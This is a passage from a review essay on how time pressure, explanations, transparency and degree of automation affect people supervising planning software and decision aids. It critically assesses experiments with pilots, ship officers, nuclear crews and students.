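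There is better evidence that the experts gave the advice more weight when hurried. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it completely), the average rose from 0.48 to 0.54 (p = 0.017). This may have been reasonable, because the experts' own estimates were less accurate under the countdown. With the AI system's help, their average error under the countdown was 12.2 points, compared with 13.6 points when they worked alone with no countdown. Practice may account for some of that improvement, since the aided round always came second.

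The table compares the five experiments that varied the deadline.

| Experiment | Deadline | Reliance under pressure | Wrong advice under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile strikes (Boussemart and colleagues) | 5 minutes, or new orders with 90 seconds left | More calls to the planner | Not tested |
| Aircraft descents (Olson and Sarter) | More or less time pressure | Not measured separately | Pilots missed more conflicts |
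| Luggage (Rieger and colleagues) | 10 or 5 seconds | No detectable increase | No sign that the aid made hurry more harmful |
| Faces (Hua and colleagues) | 10, 5 or 2 seconds | More changed answers | No significant increase in harm |
| Tissue (Rosbach and colleagues) | No limit, or 10 seconds | More weight on the advice | Equally frequent, possibly larger errors |

### Wrong advice in urgent tasks

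Two other experiments often come up in discussions of time pressure. They show how much wrong advice can harm performance in an urgent task, but neither compared a short deadline with a long one, so they don't show whether the urgency caused the harm.

*Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) describes an experiment in which Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder tested 27 commercial pilots who encountered ice during simulated landings. Ice on the wing and ice on the tail call for different responses, and a pilot who chooses wrongly may stall the aircraft. One group had no aid, another had a status display showing where the ice was, and a third had a command display showing how to respond. The displays were right 70 percent of the time. Pilots stalled in 30 percent of cases without an aid, 18 percent with accurate information and 89 percent with inaccurate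 information.

This experiment is stronger evidence than the one by Cummings and Guerlain because it included a group without an aid, and pilots did far worse with wrong information than with none. In Cummings and Guerlain's experiment, the students who got a wrong recommendation may have had a harder problem. If the pilots' stall rates applied to every encounter with ice, pilots whose aid was right 70 percent of the time would stall in about 39 percent of encounters. The aid would have to be right about 83 percent of the time for them to stall no more often than pilots without one.

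Inaccurate information caused fewer errors when pilots had the status display, because they still had to choose the response themselves. But Bragg and colleagues think a command display may be better when a pilot has to act immediately, even if it is sometimes wrong. They prefer the status display when there is more time or when a wrong action would be very dangerous.

Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman found a similar pattern in a simulated battle. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007) explain in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* that participants had to identify the most dangerous enemy unit and choose a friendly unit to attack it. One version of the software listed the possible pairings with facts such as the distance between the units. Three others recommended pairings by ranking them all, showing the best three or showing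 only the best one. The advice was right 80 percent of the time in one condition and 60 percent in the other.

Good recommendations made participants faster and more accurate. Wrong recommendations sharply reduced their accuracy, but errors in the version that only listed facts did not. Accuracy suffered most when the software was right 80 percent of the time, because people had less reason to doubt it. Showing a ranked list of every pairing instead of a single recommendation did little to prevent mistakes, so adding alternatives to a planner's screen may not help much if the software also marks one as best.

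### Why the results differ

Some deadlines were much tighter than others. Luggage screeners given ten seconds averaged 4.8 seconds on correct answers, so a five-second limit left enough time for many bags. Rieger and colleagues note that earlier experiments in which pressure increased reliance had used much tighter limits. However, the tightness of the deadline doesn't fully explain the results. People usually need five or six seconds to compare two faces, yet participants in Hua and colleagues' experiment changed their answers significantly more often with five seconds than with ten, and no more often with two than with five.

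How accurate the aid is compared with people working alone also matters. The luggage aid was right 85 percent of the time, while participants were right 88.3 percent of the time without it, so they had little reason to rely on it. The facial recognition system was right 92.3 percent of the time, and people alone only 65.3 percent. Relying on that system made sense, and more so when a shorter viewing time made people's own judgment worse. This supports the view that people adjust their reliance in the right direction, though not necessarily by the right amount.

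Advice can help more when a task is harder. Hua and colleagues first ran their experiment with an easier set of faces. The effects were in the same direction as with the harder set but were not statistically significant, probably because participants did so well without help.

All of these conditions favor heavy reliance on a route planner. Custom routes are slow to devise by hand, the planner is usually good, and a flight may need a route within minutes. Dispatchers will therefore probably rely on the planner more when they are short of time, and their average route may well improve as a result. But they would also be less likely to notice that the gap on route A was closing.

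### Why a bad plan is harder to reject than a wrong answer

The participants who judged bags or pairs of faces were answering a yes-or-no question. If the facial recognition system wrongly said that two photographs showed the same person, a participant who disagreed already had the right answer. A dispatcher who rejects a planner's route still has to find another, with less time left than before the planner proposed it. A deadline therefore makes rejecting a plan riskier in a way that these experiments don't capture. The participants who judged faces also had only a short time to view them but could take as long as they liked to answer.

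Estimating tumor cells is slightly closer to planning because the experts could move part of the way toward the advice, much as a dispatcher might keep most of a proposed route and change one leg. But the estimate is a single number, with no connected parts. The battle simulation, the strike planner and the pilots' descents are more like a supervisor's work because people had to weigh several facts together to choose or approve an action. Of these three, only the study of pilots' descents both varied the deadline and included faulty proposals.

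What happens when time runs out can also matter as much as the length of the deadline. Luggage screeners who didn't answer in time were counted as reporting no weapon, which may explain some of the weapons the hurried group missed. In its automatic mode, the Patriot missile system goes ahead with an engagement unless an operator stops it. If operators let more bad engagements through under time pressure, some would have believed the computer and others would have run out of time, and a count of approvals would not show which.

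Time pressure at work often comes from the number of decisions rather than a countdown, as Rosbach and colleagues point out about pathology. Cummings and colleagues came closer to testing this kind of pressure when they varied how often people were prompted to replan. People did worse with more prompts, even though nobody had shortened the time allowed for any one plan. An airline might therefore help a dispatcher more by assigning fewer flights during a storm than by extending the deadline for each route.

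The recent paper *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans with Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making* offers six guidelines for planning under time pressure, based on a research review and expert workshops, not an experiment. One is to prepare routines in advance. For a dispatcher, that could mean having a standard route around the storms ready before the planner proposes anything, so that rejecting route A takes seconds and doesn't leave the flight without a plan.

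## Whether explaining a plan helps supervisors judge it

If supervisors accept bad plans because they can't see how the planner reached them, designers should be able to help by making that process visible. They can make the planner more transparent, for example by displaying its weather map, or have it explain its choice, such as by stating that route A burns less fuel than route B.

Some tests of these remedies measure whether supervisors trust the planner more, some whether they understand it better, and some whether they reject more of its bad plans without also rejecting more good ones. Only an improvement in the last would show that opacity was doing harm and that the remedy works. People can come to trust an unreliable planner, and a dispatcher can understand exactly why the planner ranked route A first without realizing that the gap between the storms may close. Seeing the right data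 isn't enough either. Eight of Layton and colleagues' pilots looked at the radar and still chose the poor route between two storms.

### Why this maneuver instead of that one

A contrastive explanation tells a supervisor why the planner chose its plan over a named alternative. Jose and colleagues cite research suggesting that people who ask for an explanation usually want this kind. The explanation can be short because it leaves out whatever the two plans have in common.

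Their version explains the choices of their ship planner, which adds up seven costs for each maneuver. With these invented numbers, the planner would turn right:

| Cost | Turn right | Keep course | Slow down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of collision | 5 | 60 | 20 |
| Breaking the collision rules | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| Transition between maneuvers | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Departure from planned speed | 0 | 0 | 12 |
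| Departure from planned course | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Change from previous speed | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Change from previous course | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 25 | 80 | 50 |

The software then compares the chosen maneuver with an alternative, one cost at a time:

gain = alternative's cost − chosen maneuver's cost.

Compared with slowing down, turning right gains 15 on collision risk, 12 on planned speed, 10 on the collision rules and 6 on change of speed. It loses 12 on planned course and 6 on change of course. The software reports only the largest gain, collision risk, and ignores the losses. A gain of 15 means little to a ship's officer, so the software converts it into a distance. The officer might read that the ship will pass 400 meters from the other vessel if it turns and 250 meters if it slows down.

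The officer sees the planner's maneuver compared with the original course and with an alternative of a particular kind, such as a slower speed or a left turn. The software picks the lowest-scoring candidate of that kind. But Jose and colleagues chose the kind by hand for each scenario, and an unrealistic choice would make the planner's maneuver look better than it is. One officer in their study said that ships rarely slow down to avoid a collision, so slower alternatives were unnecessary.

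The planner's maneuver always comes out best because the alternatives are all candidates that the planner has already scored, and its own choice has the lowest total. The officer can learn something about trade-offs from these comparisons and a little about the search, but nothing about the planner's assumptions. Suppose the other vessel is about to turn, so that the true collision cost of turning right is 40 instead of 5. The total for turning right would then be 60, which is worse than 50 for slowing down. The officer would still see distances of 400 and 250 meters, because both come from the same mistaken prediction.

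Applied to flight planning, the method would show a dispatcher that route A saves 8 on fuel compared with route B. It would leave out the extra turbulence on A without indicating that anything was missing. To discover the omission, the dispatcher would need a comparison of two forecasts rather than two routes.

### What four ship's officers made of it

Jose and colleagues showed four experienced deck officers videos of four encounters, two with one other vessel and two with several. The officers could pause and rewind each video before accepting or declining the planner's maneuver. Afterwards, they rated the explanations from 0 to 10. The officers generally found the explanations useful for understanding the planner's objectives and liked having an alternative to compare. They were less sure that the explanations gave enough information for a decision, and their answers suggested that reading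 them added to the workload. One officer paid little attention to the explanations in the first encounter because the route on the map was clear enough. Another thought they could speed up decisions when several ships were involved.

The officers accepted the planner's maneuver in 12 of their 16 decisions. In one of the busier encounters, three of the four officers declined it because they wanted to talk to the other ships and make a maneuver that broke one of the collision rules. The planner considered only changes to its own ship's speed and course, so it could not compare these with an agreement between ships.

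Testing a display with four officers can reveal problems with it, but can't show how officers in general would respond. If three out of four decline a maneuver, the share of all officers who would decline it could be anywhere from about 19 to 99 percent (a 95 percent interval). Repeating the study with 400 officers would narrow that range but still wouldn't show whether explanations improve decisions. Every officer had the explanations, so there was no comparison group, and the researchers planted no bad maneuvers, so we can't tell which of the 16 decisions were right. Jose and colleagues acknowledge that the officers may have liked the explanations partly because they were new, and leave open whether explanations help people accept good maneuvers and reject bad ones.

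### Showing costs on a map

A planner can also show costs across the whole map instead of comparing two routes. In *Human-Automated Path Planning Optimization and Decision Support*, Cummings, Marquez and Roy had 34 people plan walks for astronauts on the moon. Some participants had an ordinary contour map, others had a map whose colors showed the lowest possible cost of reaching the goal from each point, and the rest had a map with both. Participants drew their own paths, and the software calculated the cost of each by one of four formulas. The simplest counted only distance, and the most complex combined the astronaut's energy use with the angle of the sun.

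The colored map made no overall difference to the quality of the paths or how long people took. Participants said afterwards that they had generally looked for the shortest path, whichever map they had.

One sign of a benefit came from trials in which the researchers warned participants that the software's cost formulas were inaccurate. When the goal was to save time, people with the colored map did better in these trials than they had with accurate formulas (p = 0.005 for color alone, p = 0.02 for color with contours). People with only contours did not improve significantly (p = 0.18). This is weak evidence that the colors helped. These trials always came last and reused earlier problems with the map rotated, so practice may explain the improvement. Also, a significant improvement in one group but not in another doesn't show that the groups differed.

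People sometimes made paths worse when they could see and adjust costs. With accurate formulas, only 2 percent of final paths were worse than the same person's first attempt. With inaccurate formulas, 6 of the 34 participants made their path worse by an average of 17 percent when trying to save time, and 12 made theirs worse by an average of 3 percent when using the most complex formula. Cummings and colleagues attribute some of the trouble with time to the cost graph below the map. A small change to a path could move its time cost by 26 percent, which led people to make more changes when they were already close to the best path.

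An earlier experiment had also found no benefit from the colored map. Marquez and Cummings (2008), in *Design and Evaluation of Path Planning Decision Support for Planetary Surface Exploration*, tested it on 27 people, who drew paths themselves in some trials and had the computer plot most of the path in others. The map did not significantly affect the paths' scores in either type of trial, and some participants said they didn't know exactly how to use it. The computer's plotting did help. On the harder of two scoring formulas, paths averaged 15.5 percent above the lowest possible score when people drew them and 0.25 percent above it when the computer plotted them. However, the trials with the computer's help always came second, after people had practiced.

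These results don't rule out that opacity makes plans harder to judge. Participants were making paths, not deciding whether to approve one, and the colors showed the planner's costs but not whether its terrain map and formulas were right.

### Watching the planner work and changing its answer

Two studies at Monash University tested whether people can tell a good optimizer from a poor one. In *Increasing User Trust in Optimisation through Feedback and Interaction* (Liu, Marriott and colleagues, 2018), participants judged schedules for electricians visiting customers who were available only at certain times. The planner was supposed to minimize the total distance travelled.

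In the first study, 28 people judged a good planner and a poor one whose schedules were 30 percent worse. For half of the schedules, they also watched the planner's progress on a screen that showed the schedule improving step by step and a chart of the total distance falling. Participants said they understood both planners better when they could watch them work. Their trust in the good planner did not change significantly, but their trust in the poor one rose. The number who trusted the poor planner more than the good one rose from 5 without the progress display to 13 with it, including six who had some experience with optimization or vehicle routing.

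The chart did not help them tell the planners apart. Liu and colleagues had found in trials that people judged a planner by how steeply the line fell, so they scaled the chart to make the slope similar for both. A falling line shows that the latest schedule is better than the first one, but not that it is close to the best possible. Similarly, if a planner displayed its progress on route A, the dispatcher might watch the score fall from 140 to 100 even though the planner's calculations never included the possibility that the gap might close.

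The second study let some participants test the schedules. Thirty participants judged a good planner, a medium one (15 percent worse) and a poor one (30 percent worse). Ten could only look at the schedules. Another ten could move customers around and see the new distance, and the last ten could also press a button that put one electrician's visits in the best order. Of the ten who could only look, five trusted the medium planner more than the good one. None of the ten with the button did. This difference would be unlikely to arise by chance (p ≈ 0.03, Fisher's exact test).

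People who could make changes by hand improved an average of 3.6 of the poor planner's six schedules and 2.4 of the medium planner's, but none of the good planner's. They were finding real faults in bad plans, which is closer to what supervisors need than a rise in trust. However, people with no background in optimization spent significantly longer on the schedules when they could change them.

Changing a plan tests how well the planner searched, but the same formula and data still produce the score after each change. A dispatcher who dragged route A around the storms would see its score rise from 100 to 108 and might trust A more. To check how the score accounts for storms, the dispatcher would also need to be able to move the storms in the planner's data.

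Knowing which planner to distrust may not be enough to correct its plans. Frame, Armstrong and Schlessman (2022), in *Decision Support Systems for Route Planning*, asked 247 people online to check and revise truck routes from four simulated planners. One planner's routes were the best available, and the others' earned 80, 60 or 40 percent as many points. Participants trusted the worst planner less than the perfect one, but their final routes were still worse with any imperfect planner than with the perfect one. Frame and colleagues suspect that people anchored on the planner's suggestion. The difference could also arise because people with the perfect planner only had to leave its routes alone, whereas the others had to find better ones. Nobody planned without a suggestion, so the experiment can't show whether bad suggestions made people's routes worse than they would have been without any.

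Before they began, some of these participants read an explanation of how the planner worked, presented as text, a flowchart or a set of worked tables. Frame and colleagues report that people found the flowchart hardest to understand, but they do not report whether any of the explanations led to better routes.

### Transparency with unmanned vehicles and in aviation

The most favorable results come from people directing several unmanned vehicles at once. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016), a software agent recommended a first-choice and a second-choice plan for each mission. Each participant worked with three levels of transparency. The researchers concluded that transparency made people more effective without additional drawbacks.

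*Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) reports two studies with similar results. Transparency could improve performance and help people trust the software to the right degree, without necessarily increasing their workload. People trusted the software more as its display showed more information, but adding information about uncertainty did not raise their trust further. This is reasonable, because learning that a forecast may be wrong should not increase trust in a plan based on it.

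Participants in *Intelligent Agent Transparency* always had a second plan to consider if they doubted the first. A dispatcher who sees only one route has no alternative to turn to, so the same amount of transparency might help less.

Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) reached a much less favorable conclusion in a US Army report, *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*. They had 24 Army aviators handle four tasks at once on a desktop simulator, including tracking a target and managing fuel. When the software estimated that a pilot had too much to do, it either took over a task or suggested that the pilot hand one over. In half the sessions, an extra panel showed the pilots this estimate and the thresholds for acting on it. They concluded that the panel increased workload and made pilots less aware of the situation, and they recommended hiding it during demanding parts of a flight.

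The averages in the report support only part of that conclusion. These figures combine the sessions in which the software took over with those in which the pilot decided:

| | Panel hidden | Panel shown |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the situation (0 to 1) | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Anticipating what comes next (0 to 1) | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Multitasking efficiency (higher is better) | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Workload as pilots rated it (0 to 100) | 61.4 | 61.0 |

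Vogl and colleagues report that pilots understood the situation slightly less well with the panel, and the published averages support this. They also report that pilots were worse at anticipating events and less efficient at multitasking with the panel, but the averages show the opposite. Pilots rated their workload about the same with and without the panel. Unless the published averages are wrong, they are a poor basis for hiding information from pilots.

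Letting the pilots decide on each handoff had a clearer benefit. They scored 0.84 on understanding when they decided and 0.64 when the software took over automatically (p < 0.001). Some of this gap may come from the test, because one question asked which tasks the software had been doing, and pilots who had handed over those tasks themselves would easily remember them. The pilots also had no plans to approve, so the experiment can't show whether transparency helps a supervisor catch a bad one.

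### Explanations that hide errors

Explanations can also make people more willing to accept wrong advice. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues reported this for answers from language models in *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models* (2025). People may take a fluent explanation as evidence that the reasoning is right.

The format matters too. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026), 50 people examined a language model's reasoning in six formats. The researchers altered some of the reasoning to contain exactly one error and asked participants to find the faulty step. The table shows the results for the three formats that participants liked best.

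| Format | Preferred by | Found the faulty step | Saw an error in correct reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| A plan, then its solution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |

The plan was the most popular format, but people missed far more errors in it than in plain reasoning. They also raised more false alarms, so greater trust alone does not explain the missed errors. An airline that chose an explanation format by asking its dispatchers which they preferred could make them worse at checking routes.

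The exact percentages are uncertain. Each participant looked for errors in only one problem, shown in all six formats, so each row is based on at most 50 answers, split between correct and altered reasoning. The formats also differed in length and wording. These plans were outlines for solving arithmetic, logic and factual questions, where a reader can check each step against the one before. A route has no such chain of steps, and the planner may have rejected thousands of others to find it.

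Lim and colleagues draw on an argument by Fok and Weld, in *In search of verifiability* (2024), that explanations help only when people can use them to verify the answer. This may account for much of the disagreement among the experiments. People who could move an electrician's visits around could check whether a better schedule existed. A falling line on a chart, or a statement that route A saves fuel, gives people a reason to accept the plan but no way to test it. A useful explanation for route A would be that the plan depends on the gap staying open, because a dispatcher can check that against the latest radar.

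### The time an explanation takes

Even a useful explanation takes time to read. In the earlier calculation of checking time, with one plan in 50 bad, a minute of checking found 63 percent of faults. Suppose that an explanation takes 20 seconds to read and then lets the supervisor find 63 percent of faults in 30 seconds. If the supervisor always checks for the best length of time, the average cost per plan is:

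| Cost of delay per second | No explanation | Explanation read at the deadline | Explanation read beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.32 | 1.07 | 0.87 |
| 0.02 | 1.81 | 1.72 | 1.32 |
| 0.03 | 1.99 | 2.22 | 1.62 |

Reading the explanation helps when delay does little harm. When the penalty for delay is 0.03 per second, supervisors who stop to read the explanation do worse than those who skip it, even though reading it doubles the speed of checking. If supervisors can read it before the penalty starts, it helps in every case.

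Jose and colleagues designed their explanations to arrive early for this reason. Their software simulates the next few moments in five-second steps until the planner first proposes a change of speed or course, then explains that future maneuver while the officer still has time to think. But predictions become less reliable the further ahead they go, so a very early explanation may describe a maneuver that the planner no longer recommends when the time comes.

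Frame and colleagues recommend short explanations when time is limited, and Jose and colleagues suggest letting supervisors request one. An officer would then not have to read about an obvious maneuver, but a supervisor who sees nothing wrong with a plan has no reason to ask. A planner could instead show a warning, without being asked, whenever a small change in its assumptions would change its choice. For route A, the warning could be one line stating that route B is better if the gap has more than about a 5 percent chance of closing.

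## Whether supervisors lose track of the situation, and which ones do

In laboratory experiments, people often recover poorly when software that has been doing most of a task fails, possibly because they have lost track of the situation. In the best-known test with professionals, nuclear operators became more aware of the situation as software did more of their work. But the faults in that test were in the plant, not the software, so the result does not show whether supervisors would notice a bad plan.

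### The claimed trade-off

The degree of automation depends on how many stages of a task the software takes on and how much it does at each one. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens distinguished four stages in 2000, which for a flight near storms might look like this:

| Stage | What the software would do |
|---|---|
| Gathering information | Collect radar images, forecasts and airspace closures |
| Analyzing it | Predict where the storms will be when the flight arrives |
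| Choosing an action | Propose route A, between the storms |
| Carrying it out | File route A |

Flyways covers the first three stages. Software that filed route A unless the dispatcher objected would cover all four.

Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, argued that as the degree of automation rises, everyday performance improves and workload falls, but people become less aware of the situation and cope worse when the automation fails. Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The losses should be sharpest when the software begins to choose the action. If so, giving dispatchers a better storm forecast would do little harm to their awareness, but giving them a finished route would do much more.

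The trade-off also includes the claim that people recover badly from automation failures because they had lost track of the situation. A full test of this claim has to measure performance while the automation works, awareness before it fails, and performance afterwards. Experimenters often measure only two of the three.

### Returning to manual planning

Endsley and Kiris (1995) ran one of the early tests, in which participants did a planning task with an automated decision aid for some time and then without it. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, report that people took longer to decide once the aid was gone. The loss was greatest in a group whose software worked much as planners do, proposing an action and carrying it out if the person agreed.

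Slow decisions don't prove that people were unaware, since they may have been out of practice or simply careful.

### Four aircraft and twelve supervisors

An experiment at MIT came closer to the work of supervising a schedule. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, had 12 people, most of them with military or flying experience, each supervise four simulated unmanned aircraft. In two half-hour missions, they had to get the aircraft to 19 targets on time, keep them away from enemy defenses and respond when their orders changed. One mission had 7 such changes and the other had 13. Three people worked with each of four tools:

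- a table of deadlines and arrival times;
- a timeline showing the same information;
- a timeline that also highlighted busy periods ahead and suggested moving a deadline;
- a timeline with software that armed and fired the weapons unless the supervisor stopped it.

Observers rated people with automatic firing the most aware, although the lumberjack effect implies that they should have been the least aware. People who received suggestions in the busier mission got the lowest ratings. Awareness did not differ significantly across the four tools overall (p = 0.112), but in the busier mission the gap between automatic firing and suggestions was significant (p = 0.034). People with automatic firing were ahead only in understanding the current situation. They were no better than the others at foreseeing what would happen next, the part of awareness that planners affect most directly.

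The suggestions seem to have done harm by giving supervisors more to do. Once the software pointed out problems far ahead, supervisors tried to perfect the whole schedule and kept asking to move deadlines. Many watched the timeline and neglected the map. Some sent aircraft straight through enemy defenses, or tried to fire at a target when the aircraft was circling a different one. A planner that keeps offering a dispatcher small improvements to later flights could similarly distract the dispatcher from current flights.

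However, the awareness ratings are hard to trust. Observers based them on four signs, including how long aircraft waited at targets unnoticed by the supervisor. Software that fires automatically shortens those waits whether or not the supervisor is paying attention, so it could have raised the ratings without improving awareness. The researchers also asked each person 12 questions per mission, such as which aircraft would reach their next point by a certain time. The answers did not agree with the observers' ratings, and the researchers dropped the answers.

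The experiment also had only three people per tool, so a rank test that counts each person once cannot give a p-value below 0.10, however clearly the groups differ. The report's warning that people with automatic firing destroyed more targets by mistake is also based on little data. The whole experiment had only eight such mistakes, and they did not differ significantly by tool (p = 0.878).

### A life-support system with three aids

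Manzey and colleagues ran a larger experiment with a clearer comparison. They trained 56 engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. When a fault occurred, such as a leaking valve, students had to find the cause, order the right repair and control the affected part by hand for the minute the repair took. Fourteen students worked without an aid throughout. The other 42 worked by hand for 40 minutes, had an aid for two hours, and then worked by hand for another 40 minutes. The aids differed in how much they did:

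| | Named the fault | Also listed what to do | Also did it if the student agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to identify a fault, with the aid | 28.3 seconds | 28.5 seconds | 20.9 seconds |
| Time oxygen was out of range, with the aid | 143 seconds | 138 seconds | 103 seconds |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis | 6 of 14 | 7 of 14 | 5 of 14 |
| Manual control after losing the aid | Improved | Improved | Slightly worse |

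While the aids worked, students with an aid diagnosed nearly every fault correctly, while those without one diagnosed about 91 percent correctly. The most automated aid helped most, as the lumberjack effect predicts.

After losing their aids, students diagnosed faults faster than they had at the start and about as accurately. The only sign of harm was in controlling the system by hand. Students who had kept controlling it themselves improved, while those whose aid had done it for them got slightly worse. This difference was significant (p < 0.05) when the researchers pooled the two less automated groups, but they describe the evidence as weak.

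In this result, the harm appeared at a later stage of automation than the lumberjack effect predicts. Automation did detectable harm when it carried out the actions, but not when it only listed them. But most of the work in planning is choosing actions, so an automated planner might do harm as soon as it proposes a plan.

Near the end of the two hours, each aid gave its first wrong diagnosis, and 18 of the 42 students followed it. Only 1 of the 14 students without an aid got that fault wrong (p ≈ 0.02, Fisher's exact test). The most automated aid misled no more students than the others, but only 14 students used it, so the true share could be anywhere from about 13 to 65 percent. At these rates, an aid would have to misdiagnose roughly one fault in five before it caused more wrong diagnoses than it prevented.

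Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than usual, but those who missed it spent no longer than when the aid was right. Manzey and colleagues think that many of those who missed it looked at the readings without taking them in. Dekker and Hollnagel might have preferred a record of which displays the students opened over talk of lost awareness, but such a record would have made these students look diligent.

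In a second experiment, with 88 students and the most automated aid, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as a student accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, then asked what the student had checked and seen. The results suggest that some students had skipped checks, and others had opened the readings but could not report what they showed. Still others had noticed that the readings contradicted the diagnosis but followed the aid anyway, so better awareness would not have helped them.

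### What the combined experiments show

Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments that varied the degree of automation. Each experiment measured routine performance and either situation awareness before a failure or performance after one. At higher degrees of automation, people performed better in routine operation and had a lower workload, but they were less aware of the situation and performed worse after a failure.

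This many experiments together are much better evidence than any one of them, but the average may not hold for every task. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues later acknowledged in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that few of the experiments had professional operators doing complex work. They also noted that a study by Calhoun, Draper and Ruff (2009) conflicts with the pattern. Its task was routing unmanned aircraft, which is closer to a dispatcher's job than controlling oxygen is.

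### Nuclear operators who did not lose track

In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning traced their disillusionment with the trade-off to four studies. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they reported a test in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. Licensed crews carried out realistic test procedures by hand and with three degrees of automated support. The crews' situational awareness rose with the degree of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning found no effect on workload or on how well crews handled failures, and concluded that designers should be cautious about applying the lumberjack effect to complex work.

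Wickens and colleagues replied in the same issue of the journal. Their most important objection is that the automation itself kept working. It guided crews through tests of the plant's pressure relief system, and the failure was a valve that did not close. Software that helps people manage faults could easily make them better at managing one. For a dispatcher, the equivalent is an airspace closing after the planner has proposed a good route, not the planner proposing a bad one. The nuclear experiment is therefore relevant to closures but provides little evidence about bad routes, and catching those is the main reason to have someone approve plans.

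They also object to how Jamieson and Skraaning measured awareness. The crews judged how important various readings were in the current state of the plant, but someone can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. Training could supply much of the knowledge needed for these judgments, although it does not by itself explain why the crews' scores rose with automation.

There were also only eight crews in each condition, which Wickens and colleagues think may have hidden real differences. If the same eight crews worked under two conditions, a difference would have to be large, about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the crews' individual differences, for researchers to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. But the small number of crews doesn't explain the awareness result well, because that effect was large enough to detect and went in the opposite direction from the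 prediction.

Two other objections matter less. Wickens and colleagues think Jamieson and Skraaning too readily dismissed the crews' own ratings, which suggested that crews felt more out of touch at higher degrees of automation, as the lumberjack effect predicts. But self-ratings are weak evidence of awareness. The experiment also did not measure routine performance, so it could not test whether automation brings benefits and costs together, though it could still have found a cost.

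Neither side has shown what happens when professionals supervise a planner that makes mistakes. There is good evidence from the pooled experiments that higher degrees of automation can harm awareness and recovery, mainly among people doing simpler work than a dispatcher's, and from the nuclear experiment that this harm is not universal. Wickens and colleagues accept that it is still unknown whether the effect extends to complex work.

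### What awareness scores can miss

The disagreement arises partly because awareness is hard to measure. Researchers who freeze a simulation and blank its screens are testing what people remember. An experienced dispatcher may not remember the altitude of every flight because the screen shows it. They could fail a question about one flight's altitude during a freeze but find the answer in two seconds at work. A higher degree of automation could lower their score simply because they have less reason to memorize such details.

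But looking things up only works for people who know when to look. If the gap on route A narrows after the dispatcher approves the route, nothing prompts the dispatcher to open the latest radar image, even though it is one click away. A researcher could distinguish the two cases by asking some questions with the screens blank and others with them on, and timing the answers. Dispatchers who answer quickly with the screens on probably know where to find the information. To learn whether they would look unprompted, the researcher would have to change the weather without telling them and see whether they notice.

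A supervisor could also answer questions about the weather correctly without knowing enough about the plan. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan describe an earlier study in which Roth and colleagues tested software that planned missions for several unmanned aircraft. The operators understood the plans but not the reasons for them, so they could not judge how good a plan was or predict what changing it would do. A good awareness test for supervisors of planning software would therefore include questions such as "What would make this route unsafe?"

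### People who keep reading the raw data

A recent experiment suggests that an average can hide large differences between people. In *Training SONAR spatial interpretation using virtual reality*, Salamon, Nicholls and colleagues (2025) taught novices to read a sonar plot, which shows a ship's direction over time. In a virtual submarine, they had to point to where the ship was and where it had been 20 seconds earlier. During the middle third of the experiment, about half of them also saw the ship's direction relative to themselves on a display wrapped around their field of view.

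On the harder trials, people with the display were about 20 degrees more accurate than people without it. After the researchers took the display away, those who had used it were about 14 degrees less accurate than those who never had. When the researchers split the display's users by how long they had looked toward the original plot, only those who had largely ignored the plot did worse than people who had never had the display. Those who had used both the plot and the display did just as well as that group.

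People chose where to look, so the split does not prove that looking at the plot protected them. Once the researchers took spatial ability into account, looking still predicted accuracy on the easier trials (p = 0.01) but no longer clearly did on the harder ones (p = 0.06). The study may also overstate the overall disadvantage. Salamon and colleagues analyzed only participants who did better than chance in the middle phase, which excluded 13 of the 40 people without the display but only 3 of the 41 with it. This would have removed mostly weak performers from the unaided group and made that group look better.

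The sonar display was always right and made no decisions, so the experiment tested learning rather than the approval of plans. It does suggest recording whether supervisors look at the underlying data as well as the plan. A dispatcher who studies the radar alongside the proposed route may stay more aware of the situation than a colleague who uses the same planner but looks only at the route.

### Which supervisors, tasks and degrees

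Experience probably helps. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025), a review of 12 articles, cites research on remote ship monitoring in which experienced operators were better at handling several alarms and at holding back from unnecessary interventions. This could help explain why nuclear crews did well where students often did not, but the two groups also did different tasks, so comparing them cannot show how much experience contributed. Long experience of dispatching might help someone notice that a gap is closing, but they might be less likely to look if the planner has given them good suggestions for years.

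Losses of situational awareness also seem to depend on the task. They are clearest when someone has to resume a task the software had been doing, and less consistent when their main job is to follow a situation or a procedure. Results can conflict even for a single task. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe earlier studies as divided on whether partly automated driving changes a driver's workload.

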